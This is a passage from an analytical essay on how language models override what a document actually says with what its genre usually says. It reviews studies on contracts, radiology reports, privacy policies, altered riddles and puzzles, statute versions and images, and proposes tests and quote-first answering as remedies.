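| The Customer may terminate on 30 days' notice. | No | Yes |
| Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice, and the Customer may terminate at once if the hotel closes. | Yes | No |
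| The Customer may terminate on 7 days' notice. | No | No |

If either party may terminate, then the customer may, so a model that checked only whether the template supports the contract's clause would pass the clause in the top row and miss that the supplier has lost its right. Checking only whether the contract supports the template would pass the clause in the middle row and miss the customer's extra right. The hotel's actual clause fails both checks.

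Like the questions in the word-list experiments, "Does this agreement allow the supplier to terminate on 30 days' notice?" gives the model something definite to look for in the text. The output also gives experienced readers the few nonstandard clauses they want to see.

None of the four studies tested a two-way comparison with a template, so the evidence for it is indirect. In the closest procedure, Yadav and Gurugubelli used copies of one small model, Gemma 4 26B, to debate each clause it had extracted. A "skeptic" copy challenged the answer, for example on whether a figure appeared word for word in the contract or was only a common value. A "supporter" had to defend the answer with exact quotations, and a "verifier" searched the contract independently. Across 120 contracts, the number of clauses that the model reported but the contract lacked fell from 524 to 287. The number of real clauses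 whose content it got wrong barely changed, from 642 to 641.

The authors think the content errors survived because the skeptic shared the priors of the model it was checking. If the same holds for contracts, a comparison with a template would catch an invented liability cap more reliably than a changed word in a termination clause. The hotel's problem is of the kind that is harder to catch. The large share of scope errors in the CUAD audit is consistent with this, since it is hard to classify a provision as saying more or less than the standard one when it covers a somewhat different set of cases.

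Putting the template in the context might also do harm, since the model could attribute the template's terms to the contract, as it might with any similar document. Running each check in a separate conversation, with only the contract and one template statement, would limit this confusion but would not remove the model's prior from training.

A clause on page 3 of a contract may give both parties a right that a definition on page 30 takes away from one of them, so the model has to check each statement against the whole agreement, not just the matching clause. Somebody also has to choose the template. A company that always starts from its own standard form can use that, but the hotel's manager would have to pick among many services agreements that differ in small ways, and each choice would produce a different list of departures. A contract fails the check whether it contradicts the template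 or omits a point, so the model has to report omissions separately.

The model might also flag more harmless differences than important ones. As an invented example, suppose an agreement contains 100 statements, five of which depart from the template, and the model catches 90% of the departures but also flags 10% of the other statements. It would flag 14 statements on average, and only four or five of them would matter. A manager could read 14 clauses in a few minutes, but at the CLAUSE models' false-alarm rates, it would flag most of the contract. A tester could measure both rates by running the comparison on matched standard and off-template versions of the same agreements.

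## Documents that leave out what their genre usually says

The hotel's agreement sets no liability limit, so if the manager asks what the limit is, the right answer is that there isn't one in the agreement. No single passage shows that the limit is missing, and none contradicts the usual cap of twelve months' fees.

In the log-odds sum, the only evidence that a term is missing is a failed search for it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how careful the search was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of similar agreements contain a cap, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of one. If a careful reader, who would overlook a cap once in 100 readings, finds none, the evidence ratio is 0.01 and the odds become 25 to 1 against a cap. If a careless reader, who would overlook it half the time, finds none, the ratio is 0.5 and the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour. A hasty reader who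 happens to see the words "7 days" in a clause can correct their mistake, but they have no such chance when the clause is missing.

The wording of a question can make a model more likely to supply a term that the document omits. For example, "What is the limit on liability?" presupposes a limit, unlike "Does the agreement limit liability?" Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-clause tests reveal little about how models handle missing clauses, because the models had to predict clauses that did exist.

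### Earlier scans that the model never saw

The clearest causal evidence comes from radiology, where researchers removed some of the genre's usual content from the training data and measured the effect on the error. Radiologists' reports on chest X-rays often compare them with the patient's previous ones. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched a public collection of about 227,000 reports for 18 keywords that can signal such a comparison, including "unchanged", "prior" and "stable", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. The share with a real comparison is somewhat lower, because a phrase like "bony change" describes only the current image.

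A model trained on radiology reports to describe a single image also learns to write comparisons with earlier images it was not given. Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, measured this in RadTex, a small model they built to write reports from chest X-rays. Of the reports it generated, 43.0% referred to an earlier imaging study. When they deleted the sentences containing such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the invented references fell by 99.8%.

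This is strong evidence that the genre's habits caused the error, but the true fall was probably smaller than the measured one. The same word filter, which looked for "prior" and "compar", was used both to clean the training reports and to count the invented references. In a sample report, the finished model still described the outline of the space between the lungs as "stable in appearance", which implies an earlier scan but passes the filter.

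The deletion also lowered RadTex's clinical accuracy score, which penalises both missed and invented findings, by 4.0%, probably because the deleted sentences contained findings as well as comparisons. One report in the collection mentions pneumonia in a sentence that opens by comparing the image with the previous one. If that whole sentence is deleted, the model trains on an image of pneumonia with a report that doesn't mention it. Ramesh and colleagues had instead deleted only the words that made the comparison. A different report-writing system scored slightly higher on all three of their accuracy measures after training on the edited reports. However, they graded it against reports from which medical annotators had also removed the comparisons, which favours a system that makes none.

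Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, left the comparisons in the training reports and gave the model the information they were based on. They trained one version of MedGemma-4B on single images. The other version also received additional views, the reason for the scan, the technique, and any earlier scans and reports for the patient, so it could learn that comparisons belong in a report only when there is something to compare.

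They then tested both versions without the extra information and counted the reports containing any of 33 words or phrases that suggest a comparison. In the detailed findings, the share of such reports fell from 22.9% for the version trained on images alone to 10.7% for the version trained with context. In the short conclusions, it fell from 43.8% to 25.8%. This method therefore removed about half the invented comparisons with little effect on accuracy, which ranged from about 1 point lower to 3 points higher across six test sets. Deletion removed nearly all of them, but with some loss of performance. The counts are rough because "increased" can describe a single image, but this affects both versions.

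Models also add other stock content. Radiologists often record that they have phoned the treating doctor about an urgent finding. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) includes an example report in which the model MedVersa invented a statement about communication with a physician.

All these models worked from images and wrote whole reports, so their rates don't predict how often a chatbot will invent a contract term. A closer parallel is the AI scribe, a product that drafts a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial scribes. Two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations, where none was possible. They had rewritten the patient's history as examination findings. Clinical notes usually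 have an examination section, so a genre prior is a plausible cause, though the audit did not test for one.

### General knowledge in answers about privacy policies

Privacy policies are closer to the hotel manager's case, because the model answers a user's question about a written document. In *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, Dewri (2025) gave GPT-4o the full privacy policy of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The policy lists 18 types of personal data and describes various purposes in other paragraphs. In one of several separate questions, Dewri asked for the purposes "stated in the policy" for each type. The policy gives no purpose for emergency contacts or location information, but the model answered that the IEEE collects emergency contacts to keep people safe and coordinate help, and location information to make its communications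 and services more relevant.

When Dewri asked for purposes "explicitly stated in the policy", the model correctly marked both types as having no stated purpose. It could therefore identify that the purposes were missing, but it didn't report this when the request implied that every item had one.

In another of Dewri's examples, GPT-4o was asked whether a user can opt out of data collection. It answered yes and pointed to the unsubscribe links in the IEEE's messages. The policy lets people edit their data and unsubscribe from messages, but doesn't mention opting out of collection. This error is harder to classify because it could reflect the many policies that do offer an opt-out, or it could come from confusing unsubscribing with opting out, which is closer to Dewri's explanation. Dewri chose these examples to illustrate kinds of error, so they don't show how common the errors are.

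In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) tested PRISMe, a browser extension they built to answer questions about the privacy policy of the site a person is visiting. The 22 participants asked it 368 questions, and the researchers counted only five hallucinations. In one, PRISMe claimed that PayPal undergoes external audits of its anonymisation practices, which PayPal's policy did not specify.

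But when a policy lacked the information, their definition allowed an answer from general knowledge as long as it was correct and the policy didn't contradict it. PRISMe did not tell users that such answers came from outside the policy, and the study doesn't report how many there were. One participant sometimes doubted whether the information came from the policy at all.

In a follow-up, Freiberger and colleagues reran 339 of the questions through a version that first searched the policy for relevant passages and had to decline to answer if it found too little support. It declined 143 times, which gives a rough idea of how often the issue arose.

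| Reason for declining | Questions |
|---|---|
| The policy did not contain the information | 45 |
| The policy was vague or only implied an answer | 42 |
| PRISMe had captured only part of the policy | 13 |
| The search missed a passage, or the question needed a reading of the whole policy | 43 |

At least 87 of the 339 questions (26%) therefore asked for something the policy left out or left vague. The original version presumably answered many of these partly from general knowledge. The new version invented nothing in the 196 answers it gave, and 185 of them were correct and faithful to the policy. Its drawback was the 43 refusals in the last row, 13% of all the questions. For instance, it declined to describe a company's security measures because its search had missed a passage listing firewalls, encryption and access controls.

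### Whether a correct guess is an error

Dewri asked about the IEEE's policy, and GPT-4o attributed to it a reason for collecting emergency contacts that the policy doesn't state, although that reason is very probably correct. A user may be able to hold an organisation to a purpose it has published, but not to one that a model guessed. A guess that fits most organisations can also be wrong for the IEEE, and nothing in the text would alert the user.

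There is a case for a more lenient rule, but only for general statements. People often ask about a document because they want help with a problem, and PRISMe's users liked its general advice. A checker can confirm that companies commonly encrypt personal data, but it can't tell whether a particular company does so from other companies' practices or from a policy that doesn't mention encryption.

Labelling general information as general solves most of the problem. A model could tell the hotel's manager, "The agreement doesn't set a limit on liability. Agreements of this kind often cap it at a year's fees." The manager can see which sentence is about the hotel's own agreement. Presenting the usual cap as part of that agreement would be a template override. A tester should therefore score what an answer attributes to the document separately from any general information. Freiberger and colleagues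 eventually let PRISMe add clearly marked general advice, but in two answers the advice still seemed inconsistent with the part based on the policy.

### Noticing that something is missing

To report a gap, a model has to notice it. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested 14 models on poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from each document, gave the model both the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list the missing lines. The score, F1, combines the precision and recall of the model's list:

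F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers but only 30.9% on code. Finding added lines was much easier. Three models that Fu and colleagues tested on added lines scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for contracts, where only one clause may be missing.

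Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no text for it to match. They found that putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help almost any reader.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, repeated the task with newer models and included 100 commercial contracts from the CUAD collection. They mainly studied the effect of stray spaces inside words, like those in a poor scan. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku were worst at finding missing lines when a moderate share of the words was broken, and did somewhat better when spaces separated every letter. The stray spaces hurt performance less when the models looked for added lines. Omissions may therefore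 be especially hard for models to notice in a badly scanned contract.

In both studies, the models had the original document and only had to compare two texts. The hotel's manager has no complete version of the agreement to give a model for comparison. To notice that the liability cap is missing, the model has to expect one, and that expectation comes from the same genre prior that can lead it to invent a cap.

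Fox and colleagues had models judge the quality of clinical notes. Each time, the model saw the transcript of a consultation and one version of the note, with no intact copy for comparison. The researchers then measured how often a flawed note scored lower than the same note without the flaw, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it omitted a fact. Changing the instructions or combining several votes did not produce a usable detector.

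Raw detection rates can hide this weakness. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists that wrongly included or omitted an item. A frontier model caught wrong inclusions only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as often as omissions, which looks fairly even. But it also proposed additions to lists that had nothing missing, so some of its successes were lucky. The study corrected for this:

adjusted detection = detection rate − false-alarm rate

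After this correction, the model's detection of omissions was no better than zero.

Fox and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. The system first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each. A version that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

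For a contract, the list of terms would have to come from the template, as in the two-way comparison, because a contract doesn't name the terms it leaves out. A model that strongly predicts a liability cap might still mark "liability limit" as stated without finding one.

### Instructions not to invent

Many developers tell the model not to make things up. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured how this instruction helps and hurts. They inserted invented facts into the text of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of connected novels and stories, and asked models about both present and absent facts. Their standard prompt told the model to give the most logical inference if the text didn't state an answer directly. Their stricter prompt also required the reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, and ended with "Don't make it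 up."

| Model | Stated facts found, standard prompt | Stated facts found, strict prompt | No invention, standard prompt | No invention, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 90.3% | 74.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 86.7% | 91.2% |

The instruction had a large effect only on GPT-5 mini, which invented much less but also missed more facts that were in the text. The measure of invention can be misleading on its own, because a model that replied "not mentioned" to every question would invent nothing and score 100%.

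Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the document is silent. If s is the share of questions that the document doesn't answer, the strict prompt changes GPT-5 mini's overall accuracy by

15.7s − 6.1(1 − s) percentage points

The strict prompt improves overall accuracy when s, the share of questions about absent facts, is above 28%. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, contracts did not mention the point in 43% of judgments. At that rate, the strict prompt would add about 3 points. But when the text filled GPT-5 mini's entire context, the strict prompt gained 17 points on absent facts and lost 17 on stated ones, so s would have to exceed 50%. At 43%, accuracy would fall by about 2 points.

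A single 40-page agreement fills perhaps a tenth of that context, and the worst losses came when the text filled more than 60% of it, so the hotel's manager should lose little by using the instruction. Someone who loads hundreds of agreements at once could lose more. The calculation also gives both mistakes equal weight, though one may be more serious. The manager may settle a claim for too little if the model invents a cap, or pursue a claim that the contract rules out if the model overlooks a real one.

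These figures measure invention in general, not template override. A model has no default answer to fall back on for facts about Balzac's characters, but it does for a liability clause, so the instruction may work less well on contracts. Unlike the other prompt, the strict one both prohibited invention and gave the model an acceptable way to report that the text had no answer. If the permitted reply produced most of the benefit, a developer could offer it without the prohibition and perhaps lose fewer real answers.

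A test on contracts could separate the two effects. The tester would take agreements that contain a liability cap and make a second version of each without the clause or any reference to it. The model would answer the same question about both versions under three prompts: a plain one, one that permits "not stated", and one that also forbids making up an answer. The tester would count an override when the model reports a usual cap for the shortened version, and a missed answer when it says "not stated" for the complete version.

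## Changed versions of familiar texts

When a drafter changes one clause of a published form, a model that recognises the form may still give the answer that is correct for the original, because the few changed words have too little influence on its output.

When a model answers wrongly about a changed version of a familiar text, it may be recalling the original or responding to the kind of text. The hotel's agreement has no famous original, so only the second could explain the wrong answer about termination. Rewording the document without changing its meaning can separate the two causes. Errors from recall should disappear, but errors from the form should persist as long as the document still looks like a services agreement.

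Most of the experiments use puzzles, because many people have published the same ones and a single changed word can reverse the answer.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain reading gives the answer. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This seems impossible, but Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is one night after Sunday, so nothing needs explaining. A model that says the horse's name is Sunday is answering the original riddle instead of the altered one.

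Nine models each answered all 60 items ten times and explained each answer in a sentence. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The table also shows how many of the 30 originals each model could complete almost verbatim from the opening words.

| Model | Originals recalled | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
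| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles. This is better evidence that the genre template overrode the text than the fall in accuracy is, because careless misreading would not lead models to look for tricks so consistently. However, the researchers recorded the style of reasoning, not whether the wrong answer was the answer to the original riddle. A model that invents a new trick is following a familiar way of answering, but it isn't necessarily recalling an answer.

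The scoring probably understates how often models looked for tricks. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per item, but some altered riddles also had a valid clever answer. So they accepted the reply that the horse's name is Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. The models' accuracy also fell under the stricter scoring.

The 100 people in the study showed the reverse pattern, with 50.5% correct on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Of their errors on the originals, 57.6% came from reading the riddle too literally. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the researchers discarded the eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models clearly knew many of the riddles. People who had memorised the originals might also have answered some altered versions from habit.

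One could also defend the models' answers by pointing to the wording, since many altered riddles still end by asking how this is possible, which suggests a puzzle. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically reasonable when most riddles have one. Expecting a document to follow its genre is reasonable in the same way. The error is keeping that expectation after the text has ruled it out, and most people did not make this error.

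### One remembered text or a familiar form

To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They compared how closely the model reproduced a riddle with how well it answered the original and altered versions. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. For a model with an even chance on each, that increase would raise its chance on the original to 59% and lower its chance on the altered version to 43%.

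Recalling a riddle therefore helped with the original but hurt with the altered version. But a drop from 50% to 43% is small compared with the overall gap of 34 points, so word-for-word recall probably explains only part of the failure. The table also shows that recall doesn't have to cause errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same number of riddles, but Opus lost 63 points on the altered versions and Gemini lost 10.

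The riddle form may not explain the rest of the gap. Qwen3.5 lost 23 points even though it recalled only one riddle nearly word for word, but it closely paraphrased many others, so it may have known the riddles and their answers without the exact wording. Every altered item was also a near-copy of a real riddle. To isolate the effect of the form, a tester would need new questions that sound like riddles, have plain answers and resemble no published riddle.

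*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the causes by adding a reworded version. One well-known puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all end up maroon. The reworded version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who switch teams by the same rule, so its answer is equally easy.

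The table gives accuracy on the 64 problems that had all three versions.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested this way did better, by 5 to 19 percentage points, once the wording no longer resembled the original. The gain is a rough estimate of the harm from recalling a particular text. GPT-4o still got 48% of the reworded problems wrong, although they were meant to be obvious. The problems still read like puzzles, so the puzzle format may have caused some of these errors, but others may be ordinary reasoning mistakes.

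Models also reused the original problem's method, as well as its answer. On the altered chameleon problem, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the original puzzle's proof technique and missed that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up. Of o1's solutions to the full set of 97 altered problems, 22 were wrong and almost identical to the original problem's solution. Scoring only final answers would miss cases like the chameleon problem. Similarly, a model answering a question about a contract could give the right notice period but explain it with a provision from the standard form.

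### Results with extended reasoning

Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This reasoning might let a model notice that Monday follows Sunday. Malek and colleagues' results suggest that it helps but isn't always enough. On their full set, o3's accuracy fell from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the altered versions, and o1's fell from 86.7% to 59.8%. GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. These models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

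Testing the same model with reasoning on and off gives a cleaner comparison. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) measures how much accuracy drops between physics problems where a familiar formula applies and problems outside its range. Reasoning cut the drop from 28 points to 13 for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, but increased it for three smaller models. The drop also varied between question sets. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no detectable drop on one set of trap questions even without reasoning, but they and a third model dropped 12 to 32 points on another set.

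Reasoning can also give a model more opportunity to reject what the text says. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often override clearly stated conditions in altered mathematics problems and puzzles. One pattern it identified is distrust of the input. A model that treated the hotel's 7 days as a drafting error would be making a similar mistake. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompts for more structured thinking reliably improved results but did not close the gap.

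### Stories with the names replaced

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro removed a cue that lets a model recognise a text and left the story intact. In their main task, the model reads a scene from a television script without the speakers' names and identifies who says each line. They compared two prompts, named after the verbatim and gist traces of memory research. In the verbatim prompt, they told the model to recall the names directly, without reasoning. In the gist prompt, they told it to work from relationships, events and personality, and not to retrieve who had said the lines.

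The three models did about as well with the verbatim prompt as with a plain one, and about 10% worse with the gist prompt. This fits the idea that they normally rely on recall, but they might also behave much the same way whatever prompt they are given.

Changing the characters' names had a much larger effect. When Chinese names replaced the English ones, GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 78.2% to 32.0%, and the other two models lost about 30 points each. Adding the gist prompt to the renamed scripts lowered accuracy slightly further, and short descriptions of the characters barely helped.

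The new names didn't make the scenes harder for people, whose accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points. But only three people took part, and two had never seen the series, so those two had little stored knowledge to lose. The models lost legitimate background knowledge, such as what a character is generally like, along with any memory of the script.

This experiment shows how much a model's success can depend on recognising a text. It does not measure template override, because the speaker the model remembered was still the right answer under a new name. The task most like answering questions about a contract was answering questions about dialogue from the series *Friends*, where accuracy fell by only 2.8 to 5.7 points. Speaker guessing may exaggerate the role of recall, because a scene often gives few clues to who is talking, whereas a contract usually states its terms.

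### The wrong version of a statute

Lawyers face a similar problem when a new statute replaces an old one. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes when it took effect in 2021, but courts generally still apply the earlier law to events before then. A dispute decided in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may therefore fall under the old law.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether models choose the right version, using 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. A model read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then named the provisions that applied. For each case, its score was

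score = provisions named in the right version ÷ provisions cited by the model, the court or both

All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed.

The models apparently knew much of the relevant law but did not use it unprompted. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when each version applies. A reminder to consider the timing of events, without any rule for choosing between the versions, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 13.5% to 47.4% and GPT-5.4's from 23.7% to 41.6%. However, Huang and colleagues tested the reminder only on old-law cases, so it might have made models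 favour old law in general and answer new-law cases less accurately.

These scores came from models with reasoning switched on, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 3% on old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort. Newer models did better but still showed the same bias. At its highest effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.3% on old-law cases and 71.7% on new-law cases.

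The models had the facts of the case but not the text of either statute, so the study does not show them neglecting a provision they had been given. The reminder's effect suggests that they made too little use of the dates. This is a failure to work out which text governs, a question the hotel's manager has already settled by pasting in the agreement.

A tester could use the same statutes to test directly for override. Under the old Succession Law, if a person's child had already died, that child's descendants could inherit in the child's place. The Civil Code extended this right to the children of a brother or sister who had died. The tester could give a model only the old provision and ask whether, under that text, a dead brother's daughter can inherit in his place. A model that answered yes would be following the newer law instead of the text it had been given. Asking the same question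 with the new provision would show whether the model understood the rule.

### Pictures with an extra leg

The same pattern appears when the evidence is an image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, showed five models pictures of familiar animals with an extra leg, such as a five-legged puma. The models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but counted the legs correctly in 2.12% of the altered ones. Across seven kinds of altered image, including logos, flags and chessboards, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer expected from the familiar version.

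A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' image-processing components could identify the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the components had captured the difference, but it had too little effect on the answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy across the seven kinds of image to 38.14%, which suggests that a familiar setting strengthens the expectation. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on some of the questions to a maximum of about 40%, after which accuracy declined.

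Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested newer models on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 3.8 points in the four models tested with it.

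Models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Models similarly have trouble noticing when a document leaves something out.

### A standard form with one clause changed

A long contract differs from a riddle in ways that could make the error more or less likely. The cowboy's riddle is a single sentence and the question is about the changed day, so the change is hard to miss. One altered clause makes up much less of a 40-page contract, and the standard pages around it could make the form more recognizable to the model. But the contract may state its answer outright, while many riddles require an inference. None of these experiments varied the length of the text, so they can't show which difference matters more.

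The originals also differ in how well models can reproduce them. All nine models could complete one widely circulated riddle nearly word for word, and six could complete another, but no model could complete some of the others. Many contracts have no single original that a model could reproduce so well, and even a published form may appear much less often in training data than a widely circulated riddle.

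An amended standard contract would make a good test. The tester would take a published form in which the special conditions override the general ones, and reverse that order. A second version would make the same change but reword the whole document so that it no longer matched the published text. The tester would then ask the model which conditions prevail, giving it a one-page extract and the full contract in each wording.

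If the model gives the published order only when the wording is familiar, it is probably reproducing the form from memory. If it gives that order for both versions, the cause is more likely to be general patterns it learned from such contracts. Comparing its answers on the extract and the full contract would show whether length makes either problem worse.

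## Requiring quotations before the answer

The hotel's manager could tell the chatbot to copy out the relevant clause before it answers. This is quote-first answering, and a careful version has five steps:

1. The model searches the whole agreement for passages about ending it, including any that use words such as "cancel" or "expire" instead of "terminate".
2. It copies each passage exactly. Here there is only one: "The Customer may terminate this Agreement on 7 days' written notice."
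3. A simple program looks for the copied words in the agreement and rejects any quotation it can't find.
4. The model answers from the copied text alone: "The customer may terminate, on 7 days' written notice. The quoted text gives the cleaning company no such right."
5. If no passage qualifies, the model answers "not stated".

The program catches the error when the model quotes the genre's default wording instead of the document's. If the model "quotes" a clause letting either party terminate on 30 days' notice, the search fails because the agreement contains no such words. If the manager asks about the limit on liability, the model should find nothing to copy and go to step 5.

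Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends that, for documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, users ask the model to extract word-for-word quotes before it performs the main task. In its example, the model reviews a privacy policy, says so if it finds no relevant quotes, and bases its analysis only on those it extracted.

### Why the order matters

A model writes each piece of its output on the basis of everything before it. If the quotation q comes before the answer a, the probability of the two together is

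P(q, a | Q, C) = P(q | Q, C) × P(a | q, Q, C)

where Q is the question and C the context, as before. If the answer comes first, it is

P(a, q | Q, C) = P(a | Q, C) × P(q | a, Q, C)

In the second formula, the factor for the answer doesn't contain q. Once the model has written "either party", a later citation can't change those words, and the model may pick a clause that seems to fit (a post-rationalised citation).

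When a model quotes the clause before answering, the clause appears twice in the context, once on its own page and again right beside the answer. Two earlier results suggest that this should help. Repeating a statement made small models more likely to follow it, and Sun and colleagues' models had little trouble with copying, the first step here, even when passages contradicted what they had learned in training. In the log-odds sum, quoting first strengthens the evidence but leaves the prior unchanged.

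The order of the visible text matters less for a model that reasons at length before it replies. Such a model might settle on "either party" in its reasoning and then choose a quotation to match. It might also find the clause while reasoning, answer correctly and add the citation last.

No study covered here has tested quote-first answering on off-template clauses; the evidence comes from medical guidelines, court citations, research papers and general questions. A direct test could run the 200 pairs of agreements under three prompts: answer only, answer then quote, and quote then answer. If the order matters, quoting first should produce fewer overrides than answering first. If the two do equally well, the benefit probably comes from asking for evidence in either order.

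### Getting an exact copy

A check for exact copying needs rules about what counts as exact. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of medical answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) accepted quotations that matched the source character for character, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and the style of dashes and quotation marks. They also accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle if the parts on either side appeared in the source in the same order.

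The last rule would be dangerous for contracts. Suppose a clause reads, "Either party may terminate this Agreement, except that the Supplier may not do so in the first year, on 30 days' written notice." A model could replace the exception with an ellipsis, making an unusual clause look standard, and still pass the check. Even an unbroken quotation can mislead if it starts too late. For example, "may terminate this Agreement on 7 days' written notice" leaves out who may terminate. A checker for contracts should therefore reject ellipses and require whole clauses.

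Instructions alone don't reliably produce faithful copies. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short reports. The reports in each pair differed only in their main claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. They measured the gap between the two, meaning how much less often a model reported the contradictory claim faithfully. When asked for the report's conclusion almost word for word, most open models had smaller gaps than in other tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 45.4 percentage points, the largest in the study.

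This probably overstates the problem for contracts, since a model has little reason to object to a clause about who can cancel a cleaning contract. The gaps were largest for dangerous or offensive claims and close to zero on subjects where models had no firm belief. When Claude summarised the safety-related reports, it also refused far more often than it silently reversed the claim.

Zahraei and colleagues also told models to report only what the document contained. The median improvement across 15 models was 8.8 points, but five models got worse. The instruction banned any comment, including the separate disclaimers that some models had previously added after reporting the claim accurately. A manager who wants to hear that a clause is unusual should therefore ask for comments separately instead of forbidding them.

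Software can also force quotations to be exact. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that restricts what the model can write after it opens a square bracket. The system sets the probability of every next piece of text to zero unless the piece continues an exact passage from the source or closes the bracket. With three small open models, 98% to 100% of the quotations were exact. When the same models were only told to quote, 37% to 96% were exact, depending on the model and the question set. The system's few failures seem to have occurred when a model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single piece, which didn't trigger the restriction.

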